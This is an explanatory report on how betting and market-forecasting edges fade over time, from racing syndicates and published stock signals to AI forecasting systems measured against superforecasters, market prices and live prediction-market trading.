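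The favourite-longshot bias has lasted much longer for a similar reason. A bettor who knows about it can lose less, but can't make a profit from it alone. Nearly 70 years after Griffith documented the bias, *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) reported that bets on American horses at even money return 85 cents on the dollar, while bets at 30-to-1 return 63 cents.

Hong Kong seems to lack this bias, and Johnson and colleagues cite research suggesting that the syndicates may have removed it. But some of that research dates from 1988, when Woods's operation was still young and Benter had not yet returned to Hong Kong, so the syndicates can hardly be the whole explanation.

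There seems to be no data series that tracks the accuracy of football odds over several decades. But Hegarty and Whelan's comparison of two betting markets shows that a bias can persist in ordinary odds even when anyone can see the more accurate Asian handicap odds on the same matches. Bookmakers' margins and stake limits make it hard to profit from the difference.

### When the world changes

A model can lose its edge even if no rival learns anything. Football teams change players and managers, so a model that is never updated would soon be rating teams as they used to be.

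Racing conditions can change within an afternoon. The Hong Kong tracks often move the inside rail before the later races so that horses on the inside can run on fresh grass. Johnson and colleagues found that an inside start at Happy Valley helped more in the last three races of a meeting than in the first three. A model with one fixed value for starting position would misjudge its effect for part of every race day. Such changes also create new errors in the odds, so a team that notices a change first can profit.

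### What happened to published stock-market signals

The best measurements of fading come from the stock market, where researchers have published hundreds of signals that seemed to predict which shares would do well. McLean and Pontiff (*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, 2016) rebuilt 97 of these signals from 80 studies. For most of them, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that the signal ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest. They then compared how the signals performed in three periods.

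| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

After adjusting for differences between the signals, McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. The first drop came before publication, so it mostly reflects signals that looked good partly by luck, though some traders may have seen early drafts. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who learned of the signals from the published studies.

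Other findings also suggest that traders copied the published signals. After a signal was published, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did bets against the shares it ranked lowest. Returns fell less when a signal relied on shares that are hard to trade, which would make it more expensive to copy. A published signal's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published signals and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same traders were using all the published signals.

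Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, dispute how much of the fall comes from copying. They studied 72 signals and kept the 60 they could reproduce reasonably well. The Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) fell by 43% after publication. The fall was about five percentage points larger for each later year of publication, and the year of publication explained 30% of the differences between signals.

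A later date could mean that copiers had become faster, or that researchers had tried more ideas before finding one that worked. Other measures pointed to the second explanation. Signals that took more steps to calculate faded more, as did those whose original results depended heavily on a few shares. These signs of overfitting explained another 15% of the differences, while measures of how easily traders could copy a signal added almost nothing.

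The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Falck and colleagues explain why some signals faded more than others, and copying could have reduced the returns on all of them by a similar amount without showing up in that comparison. If luck alone explained the decline, returns should have fallen when the original sample ended and then stayed level, but McLean and Pontiff found a second fall after publication.

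Evidence from other countries doesn't settle whether returns fall because rivals copy a signal or because the original result was lucky. *Anomalies across the globe* examined 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Copiers may have concentrated there because American shares are cheap to trade. But many of the signals were also discovered in American data, so lucky results would be most likely to disappear there.

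### Estimating a half-life

McLean and Pontiff's averages allow a rough estimate of speed. Suppose that 26% of the original return was luck and that the remaining 74% was real and began to fade at publication. Over the next 13 years, the average return was 42% of the original, so the real part averaged 0.42/0.74, or 57%, of its starting level. If it shrank at a constant yearly rate k over T years, then

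(1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT) = 0.57.

With T = 13, k is about 0.097, and the half-life is ln 2/k, or about seven years.

If none of the first 26% fall was due to luck and traders began copying as soon as the original sample ended, a half-life of about five years would fit that fall. But at that rate, only 25% of the original return would have remained, on average, after publication, and 42% did. So either the first fall was largely due to luck, or the fading slowed down. McLean and Pontiff know of no theory that predicts how long the fading should take or what shape it should have.

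| What fades | Half-life | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real part of a stock signal's return, after publication | About 7 years | Assumes a constant rate and uses averages over many signals |
| Weight of an old football result in Dixon and Coles's model | About 1 year | Measures how fast teams change, not how fast an edge disappears |
| Benter's edge in Hong Kong | None can be calculated | No accuracy scores for his model in later seasons |
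| Favourite-longshot bias in American racing | None visible after nearly 70 years | Too small to exploit by itself |

Benter's method had roughly ten good years in Hong Kong, an estimate based only on the timing of events. His first good season was 1988–89, and he says competition began to erode profits there around the time his American business took off in the late 1990s.

Applying the seven-year figure to betting would be a guess. Falck and colleagues note that copying is a much smaller concern for investors whose ideas are private and leak out slowly. A syndicate's factors are private too, so its edge may last longer than a published signal's. But where price impact limits the stakes, a syndicate's profits fade faster than its edge. Halving the edge cuts the profit by about three-quarters, so if the edge halved every seven years, the profit would halve about every three and a half.

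### Why some edge should survive

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave a reason to expect that an edge will never disappear completely. Their paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, describes a market where traders can either pay for a signal about an asset's future return or pay nothing and learn what they can from the price.

If the price revealed everything in the signal, nobody would have a reason to pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price would contain none of that information, and a single trader who bought the signal could profit. The market settles between these extremes, at the point where paying and not paying are equally attractive. In their model, this happens when

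(variance of the return given the price) / (variance given the signal) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If the signal is free, the ratio is 1 and the price is as informative as the signal. If ac is 0.05, people who rely on the price face about 10.5% more variance than people who bought the signal. The more expensive the information, the more of it stays out of the price.

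The example of several teams backing one horse is similar. If finding the horse costs each team $4 in staff and computing, five teams can just cover their costs but a sixth would lose money, so the edge stops shrinking at 2.9%. If the cost falls to 32 cents per team, 20 teams can cover their costs and the edge falls to 0.8%.

Benter's success 32 years after he arrived in Hong Kong and the presence of about 20 computer teams in New York's pools both fit the theory, but neither is a strong test of it. The New York teams receive rebates, so some may lose money on their bets before the rebate. New teams may also keep replacing failed ones, which would keep the number near 20 even if most teams lost money.

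The theory also doesn't explain why one team would keep getting rich. The last team to enter should barely cover its costs, so a team that earns much more must have better or cheaper research than its rivals. Research has become expensive. Dye says some Hong Kong teams now have more than 200 people, including some who watch replays and others who turn the information into prices.

### A fixed model and a team that keeps working

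Benter kept changing his model and expanding where he used it, so his team's long record is weak evidence of how well his 1994 model would do today. The model had about 20 factors when he returned to Hong Kong in 1988 and more than 120 by the time he moved back to Pittsburgh. He was still adding to it in 2018, when he was studying how much a horse improves after moving to a new trainer. He also expanded into American racing as its data became easier to collect.

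If rivals erode an edge with a half-life of seven years, it shrinks by about 9.4% a year. A team with a 5% edge must then find improvements worth nearly half a percentage point every year to maintain it. If the team stops, its edge falls to 2.5% in seven years and 1.25% in 14. If it keeps improving, outsiders may think it has a method that never becomes less effective.

Someone could directly measure how fast a betting method loses its advantage by leaving a model unchanged and recording each season how much information it adds to the odds. The model would still receive current data for each race, but its factors and weights would stay fixed. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Hong Kong racing. A syndicate could easily run one on its old models, but it would have little reason to share the results.

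## How do AI forecasters compare with the best people and with market prices?

Betting syndicates keep their forecasts secret, so outsiders have to judge them by their bets and profits. Many AI forecasters enter public tournaments, which record every probability before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers can therefore compare AI systems with superforecasters and with market prices, even if the systems never place a bet. By late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as the best people on the kinds of questions used in these tournaments. There is much less evidence that their forecasts contain information that market prices don't already reflect.

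### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster starts from a question in ordinary language, such as whether OpenAI will file to list its shares before 15 March 2026, and has to find the relevant facts itself, whereas a racing model calculates probabilities from a fixed list of measurements. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The language model learned from text written up to a certain date, so it needs to search for anything more recent.

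Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. It works in three steps:

1. **Search.** Ten copies of a model research the question separately. Each decides what to look up and uses the results to choose its next search.
2. **Combination.** Another copy, the supervisor, reads all ten forecasts, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise takes the average of the ten.
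3. **Calibration.** A formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge.

If p is the forecast before calibration and q the forecast after it, the formula is

ln[q/(1 − q)] = √3 × ln[p/(1 − p)].

A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, one of 80% becomes 92%, and one of 50% stays where it is.

Alur and colleagues tested these steps on 498 questions. A single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging ten forecasts improved the score to 0.1140, and calibrating that average improved it to 0.1076. The supervisor helped only when it could search. When it just read the ten forecasts and chose its own figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average.

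Search made the largest difference on current events. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts in August 2025, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Cassi, a forecasting company, uses a similar design. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce a single forecast. If a market price exists and the forecast is far from it, a model reconsiders the forecast and may change it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. It resembles Benter's second stage, but a model decides case by case how much to trust the price instead of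 using fixed weights estimated from past races.

### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions in two equal groups. Software generates the **dataset questions** from published statistics, such as share prices and economic figures. The **market questions** come from four forecasting platforms (Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and cover topics such as elections, wars and sport. The overall score gives each group the same weight.

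In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and the xAI and DeepMind systems could easily be a little worse. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these a better test of judgment than dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data.

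Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also by Good Judgment, adds that about eight people answered each question, half the minimum for one of the company's basic projects.

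The lack of teamwork probably makes the human score too low, while the score's age could favour either side. When people and systems answered different market questions, ForecastBench compares them by subtracting the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems face a harder comparison than the superforecasters did. The human sample is also small, as only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and these count for half of the overall human score.

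Bridgewater's system answered the same questions as the superforecasters and scored 0.1076 against their 0.1110. But the events had already happened when the system answered, so a search could reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with several suspected leaks, its score worsened by less than 1%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, still calls results of this kind inconclusive and recommends live tournaments instead.

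The Forecasting Research Institute said in July that it would hold a new round with superforecasters in the autumn. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### Current professionals against current bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, already has up-to-date human scores. Each season it compares a team of ten experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

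100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for it).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. The last column converts each score into a typical (geometric average) difference between the teams' probabilities.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the Pros' |
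|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 10.7% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 8.5% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16.2% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18.2% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% range of roughly −6.5 to +6. Either team could be noticeably better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

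These results answer part of Good Judgment's objection, because the Pros are forecasting now and can read and discuss each other's predictions. They also get three days for each question, while the bots get an hour and a half, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Good Judgment's July statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin" is no longer true.

Individual Pros still have a small lead over individual bots. In the summer ranking of individual forecasters, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Since the two teams scored nearly the same, the bots seem to gain more than the Pros when Metaculus combines their forecasts. Adding more bots doesn't keep helping, though. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, presumably because weak bots outnumbered good ones.

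Bots also do well against people in the Metaculus Cup tournaments. On 20 August they held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In it, de Neufville withdraws the claim he made a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but he warns that these tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

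Few scores are available for the newest models. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, so a model released in November 2026 can't appear there until late December. In spring, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions but different models or search tools. GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points, ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet (8.9), GPT-5.2 (8.6) and the older o3 (8.5), but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Giving a model more time to reason helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

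### What would someone score by copying the price?

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. An entrant could therefore get a respectable score by copying that price, without doing any research. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and on 26 of 122 questions it repeated the price exactly.

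Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50. For market questions, the index is

100 × (1 − √(C + d)),

where C is the average Brier score of the price on the day forecasts are due, and d is how much worse the forecaster's Brier score is than that price's. In August 2026 C was 0.0769. Someone who submitted the price on the due date would have d = 0 and an index of 72.3. The price that forecasters actually saw was ten days older and slightly less accurate, with d = 0.0076, so copying it would earn 70.9.

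| Forecaster | d (negative is better than the price) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, version of May 2026 | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copier of the price shown | 0.0076 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own AI entries, shown the price (median) | 0.025 | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own AI entries, not shown the price (median) | 0.158 | 51.5 |

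ForecastBench's own entries, which use standard models without special tools, would have done better by repeating the market price they were shown. When they weren't shown the price, they did barely better than answering 50% every time. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

Good Judgment correctly reported in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The formula also explains this drop, because C had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. On April's scale, Cassi's newer system would have scored about 81.5, compared with the superforecasters' 80.3, so the AI lead reflects a real improvement.

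### Do any of them beat the price?

Dominus then tested 527 entries separately. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

The figure of 442 slightly exaggerates how badly the entrants did. Dominus says they lost to the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which was more accurate. An entrant that copied the shown price could fail this test, so some of the 442 may have been no less accurate than the shown price.

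Dominus argues that the p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the obvious human group to test, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had done so well on largely the same questions. About 90 entries were close enough to the price that they might have had no true advantage or disadvantage. If none of them had any, and their results were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.004.

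ForecastBench also gives forecasters little room to beat the price. About half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where the price is nearly always right. Some of its "prices" are weaker benchmarks than a betting market's, since Manifold uses play money and Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. A system that beat these prices might still lose to a heavily traded real-money market.

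### Does AI improve the price when combined with it?

An AI forecaster that is less accurate than the market price could still have information that the price doesn't reflect, as Benter's simple model did. We can test this by checking whether combining the two gives more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

Alur and colleagues did this on 322 busy prediction markets about politics, economics and technology. They made forecasts on five dates for each market, or 1,610 in all.

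| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Bridgewater's system | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Both combined | 0.106 |

The best combination gave about a third of the weight to the AI's forecast and two-thirds to the market price. If the price were 40% and the AI's forecast were 55%, the combined forecast would be 45%. The 95% range for the AI's weight was 12% to 47%, so the AI's forecast seems to have contributed something. Each question was scored with weights estimated from the other questions.

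This is the best evidence so far that an AI forecaster has information that a busy market's price doesn't reflect, but it comes from the system's own developers. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the true uncertainty is larger than it would be with 1,610 independent questions. The events had also already happened, and any answers that leaked through the search would look like information beyond the price. In the live test on 64 markets, which rules out such leaks, the system scored 0.1002 and the price 0.1111, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

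Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a more negative conclusion from 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Adding an AI model's forecast to the market price improved the average logarithmic score by about 0.001, and this gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026. Adding superforecasters' forecasts improved the score by about 0.09.

The table puts these figures beside Benter's, whose gain over the odds was about 0.041 per ten-runner race on the same scale.

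| Forecaster | Gain in logarithmic score | Bets needed to double a bank, with no charges |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, ForecastBench | 0.001 | about 690 |
| Benter's fuller model, ten-runner races | 0.041 | about 17 |
| Superforecasters, one round | 0.09 | about 8 |

It's hard to believe that superforecasters working mostly alone had more than twice Benter's advantage over a serious betting market. The superforecasters' figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions, some of which had no real-money price, so it probably reflects some luck and some prices that were easy to beat.

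The AI figure depends heavily on Vaticinus Research's correction for overfitting. Adding even a useless forecast to a fitted formula improves the fit by about 1/(2n) on n questions. For 50 questions that is 0.01, ten times the reported gain. But Vaticinus Research got a similar answer when it tested the combination on questions it hadn't used for fitting, which makes the near-zero average more credible.

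But the average covers 342 combinations of models and instructions, many of them old or without good search, so it is weak evidence about the best specialised systems. Vaticinus Research found a somewhat larger gain for outside entries that do their own research, though it calls this evidence fragile. The two studies are therefore compatible. An ordinary language model adds almost no information to the market price, while a system that searches well and combines many forecasts may add a little.

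A test by the Financial Times on American interest-rate decisions points the same way. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system did about as well as the market on decisions since November 2024, while superforecasters did better. The AI's explanations referred to market-based trackers, so it would be expected to match the market. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight of these decisions a year, which is too few to establish a small difference. In September 2025, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, so a market forecast of 92% would have a Brier score of 0.0064, against a perfect zero for the superforecasters. Forecasting 100% therefore improves the score very little if the forecast is right, but carries a heavy penalty if it is wrong.

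### How good were the predictions of parity?

In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues estimated when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system was 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters, and the best score had improved by 0.015 in the previous year. They extended the trend and estimated a date of November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

| Questions | Predicted date of parity | What happened |
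|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May |
| Market | August 2026 | Cassi moved ahead on 29 June |
| All | November 2026 | Several systems were statistically level by July, with superforecasters still narrowly first |

The predictions for the two types of question were one or two months late, which is very accurate for such a forecast. The overall prediction is harder to score because it depends on what counts as parity. If a statistical tie is enough, AI reached parity about four months early. If an AI system has to rank first, the July results don't settle whether AI has reached parity.

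People's expectations were much further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) mentions a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In a survey published in February 2026 on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Cowen's estimate looks best so far.

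Some superforecasters thought the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that, with so many systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance. Luck could reasonably explain a brief lead by one entry, but not why bots also caught up with the Pros on Metaculus, where the questions and human forecasters were different.

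### Is there a ceiling near human performance?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly those working in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the uncertainty is irreducible. If an election depends on events that nobody can foresee, more intelligence won't help, and skilled people may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted.

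The blogger Scott Alexander expects AI to keep improving. His July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, considers a future in which bots reliably outperform the best human forecasters.

Both sides can accept that a limit exists, since even a forecaster who knew every event's true chance wouldn't get a perfect Brier score. They disagree about how far the best people still are from that limit, which nobody can measure directly because the true chances are unknown.

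On the superforecasters' 57 market questions, the market price scored 0.1003 and the superforecasters scored 0.0830, where lower is better. Unless they were lucky, at least 17% of the price's score came from avoidable error. On the busy markets that Alur and colleagues studied, combining the AI's forecast with the price lowered the score by about 4%. These figures show that forecasters can improve on market prices, but not how much better than the best people a forecaster could be.

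The Metaculus scores fit either view. Bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one point by summer. A ceiling near human performance would produce this pattern, but each season's score is uncertain enough that bots could have improved by several more points.

Forecasts about AI itself suggest that both people and machines have room to improve. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then did. One such miss proves little, but forecasters could correct for errors that go in the same direction year after year. AI forecasters that match the best people but share these errors have therefore not reached the limit of forecasting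 accuracy.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to give current teams of superforecasters and current AI systems the same new geopolitical questions, keep their forecasts hidden from each other, and let both update for months. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if AI took a clear and growing lead, but they would look right if it stayed level with the teams on geopolitics for several years while pulling ahead on other subjects.

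The smaller a forecaster's lead, the more questions it takes to tell skill from luck. In the spring season on Metaculus, the standard deviation of the head-to-head score was about 18 points per question. The formula n = (2σ/e)² therefore gives about 50 questions for a 5-point lead and about 330 for a 2-point lead. Metaculus asks its Pros about 100 questions a season across all subjects, so a small lead on geopolitics could take well over a year to detect.

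The rules would also have to limit which tools the human forecasters can use. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If they can also see a strong AI system's forecast, they can copy it, and AI could never do much better than them, however good it became.

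## What have AI forecasters earned in live markets?

By mid-2026, the owners of some AI forecasters were trading on the forecasts, and a few reported very large returns. These reports are hard to check because they come from the owners and their investors. Public trading records cover millions of accounts but rarely show which ones use AI.

### From $35 to $2 million

Theo Summer, the founder of Preseen, told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander reported this in his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post and said he believed it. Agarwal (2026), who invested in Preseen, gives the figure as roughly $1.9 million in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* and says Summer made the money before the company existed.

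Alexander describes the gain as 100,000-fold, but going from $35 to $2 million is a 57,000-fold increase. The average growth rate is

ln(57,000) / 7 = 1.56 per month,

which means that the account multiplied by 4.8 every month, or doubled about every two weeks. The table shows how many even-money bets a Kelly bettor would need for the same growth, betting one at a time with no charges and no effect on prices.

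| Edge on each bet | Bets needed | Bets per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,800 | 41 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 10 |
| 20% | 540 | 2.6 |

An AI could research 41 bets a day, which a person could hardly do, so the growth is possible without an enormous edge as long as the stakes stay small. If the account had grown at a constant rate, it would have held only about $8,400 halfway through the seven months and made its second million in the last two weeks.

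Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat his 57,000-fold gain. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for it too. A second gain of that size would have produced $114 billion. The total amount traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

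Benter's estimate that a bettor can win at most 0.25% to 0.5% of turnover gives a more realistic limit. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) puts Kalshi's turnover at $24.4 billion from January 2024 to March 2026, an average of about $6.3 billion every seven months. The limit would then be $16 million to $32 million, well above $2 million. The founder's AI probably exhausted the easy profits in some of Kalshi's markets and couldn't beat the rest because their prices were too accurate.

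Those markets can't all have been tiny. Benter's estimate implies a profit of $45 or less per contract in the smaller half of Kalshi's contracts, so earning $2 million would take at least 44,000 of them. Alexander says an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. At 300 a week, the average profit would have been about $220 per market, which requires larger markets or less accurate prices than Benter's estimate assumes.

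The other company in Alexander's post, FutureSearch, said its AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a **market-neutral** portfolio, which balances bets on some shares with bets against others so that the market's overall direction has little effect on returns. For comparison, the published signals that McLean and Pontiff studied earned about 7% a year in their original samples. FutureSearch also said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

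Alexander notes that the stock-market result could be luck, and he doesn't say how long it took. If the 25% is a yearly lead and the portfolio's returns have a standard deviation of 15% a year, the lead would take about a year and a half to reach two standard errors.

### What do the trading records show?

Most studies of traders' profits use Polymarket's public records, because Kalshi's published trade reports don't identify users.

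In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed about two million Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025 for Bloomberg. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. The definition comes from Joshua Della Vedova, whose study found that automated traders profit from how they execute trades. Bots made $131 million and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the bots' gains went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000, while most bots lost money.

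A simple program that posts buying and selling prices all day or a very active person would count as a bot. An AI that researched ten questions a day and placed one bet on each might not count until it had made 1,000 trades. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes a surge in AI bots that forecast from news and market signals, but Bloomberg's figures don't show how much of the $131 million these AI bots made.

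The bots also earned little on each dollar they traded. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports Bloomberg's finding that 5% of accounts accounted for 75% of trading volume. Polymarket's turnover was about $28 billion between January 2024 and March 2026, so the bots probably kept less than 1% of what they traded, compared with the 2.5% that Ranogajec's syndicate reportedly made.

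Other studies find that a few accounts take most of the profits. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Jia and Sun estimated the profits of 1.54 million accounts. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much money each of 3.1 million accounts traded.

| Study | Group | Share |
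|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues | Top 1% of profitable accounts | 76.5% of all gains |
| Jia and Sun | Top 1% of all accounts | 89.2% of all gains |
| *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* | Top 1% of all accounts by money traded | 79.2% of all money traded |

The first two figures are compatible because only about a third of accounts make a profit, so 1% of all accounts is a larger group than 1% of the profitable ones. Neither figure is good evidence of skill, because if 1% of accounts trade 79% of the money, a few accounts would take most of the gains even if every result were luck. The trading shares are uncertain because some users trade back and forth to earn rewards. Silverman and colleagues point out that this inflates volume but should hardly affect profits.

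### Six language models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, a trading contest, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, could search the web and make notes, and decided whether to trade. It could put at most 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket.

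| Model | Return on Kalshi | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket | Trades on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20, test version | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

The models lost about $14,400 of their $60,000 on Kalshi, or roughly $5 per trade. The way they traded probably explains part of the loss. They accepted prices already on offer, and the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. When they closed a position early, they made a profit only 19% to 32% of the time. Models that did more research didn't earn more.

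The smaller losses on Polymarket are weak evidence that the models did better there. They could search the whole exchange for good bets, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of markets. But they also traded much less on Polymarket, and keeping most of their money in cash limited their losses.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models with simulated money for three days. Their returns on Polymarket ranged from −10.1% to +6.0%, but the paper acknowledges that this period is far too short to draw conclusions from.

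The contest tested general models with standard instructions, so it doesn't contradict Preseen's result. Agarwal says Preseen runs separate agents on official records and other data, reconciles their estimates and calibrates the answer. But the contest shows that in early 2026 an ordinary model with a search tool and a trading account was likely to lose money, though newer models may do better.

### Three ways to earn the same profit

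A good forecaster, a fast trader and a tireless searcher can look alike to an outsider. In this invented example, each expects to make $1,000 a week.

| Source of profit | How the trader earns $1,000 | What would end the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Better probabilities | Stakes $10,000 in one busy market with a 10% edge | The market learns what the trader knows |
| Faster reaction | Buys 20,000 contracts at 90 cents just after news makes them worth 95 | A delay of a few seconds |
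| Tireless search | Stakes $50 in each of 200 neglected markets with a 10% edge | Other searchers find the same markets |

The evidence is strongest for speed and good execution. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accept the prices available. According to Quantpedia's summary of Della Vedova's study, traders' accuracy had almost no connection with their profit, because accurate traders often bought after the price had moved.

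However, Della Vedova measured accuracy by how often traders picked the winning side, which is a poor measure of forecasting skill. Someone who buys only 95-cent favourites is right almost every time and may still lose money. Buying early at a good price can itself be a sign of skill, which is the idea behind the closing-price test. The Jerusalem Post reports that the skilled traders in Gomez-Cram and colleagues' study tended to react first to new information. This could reflect faster reaction, better judgment of what the news meant, or both.

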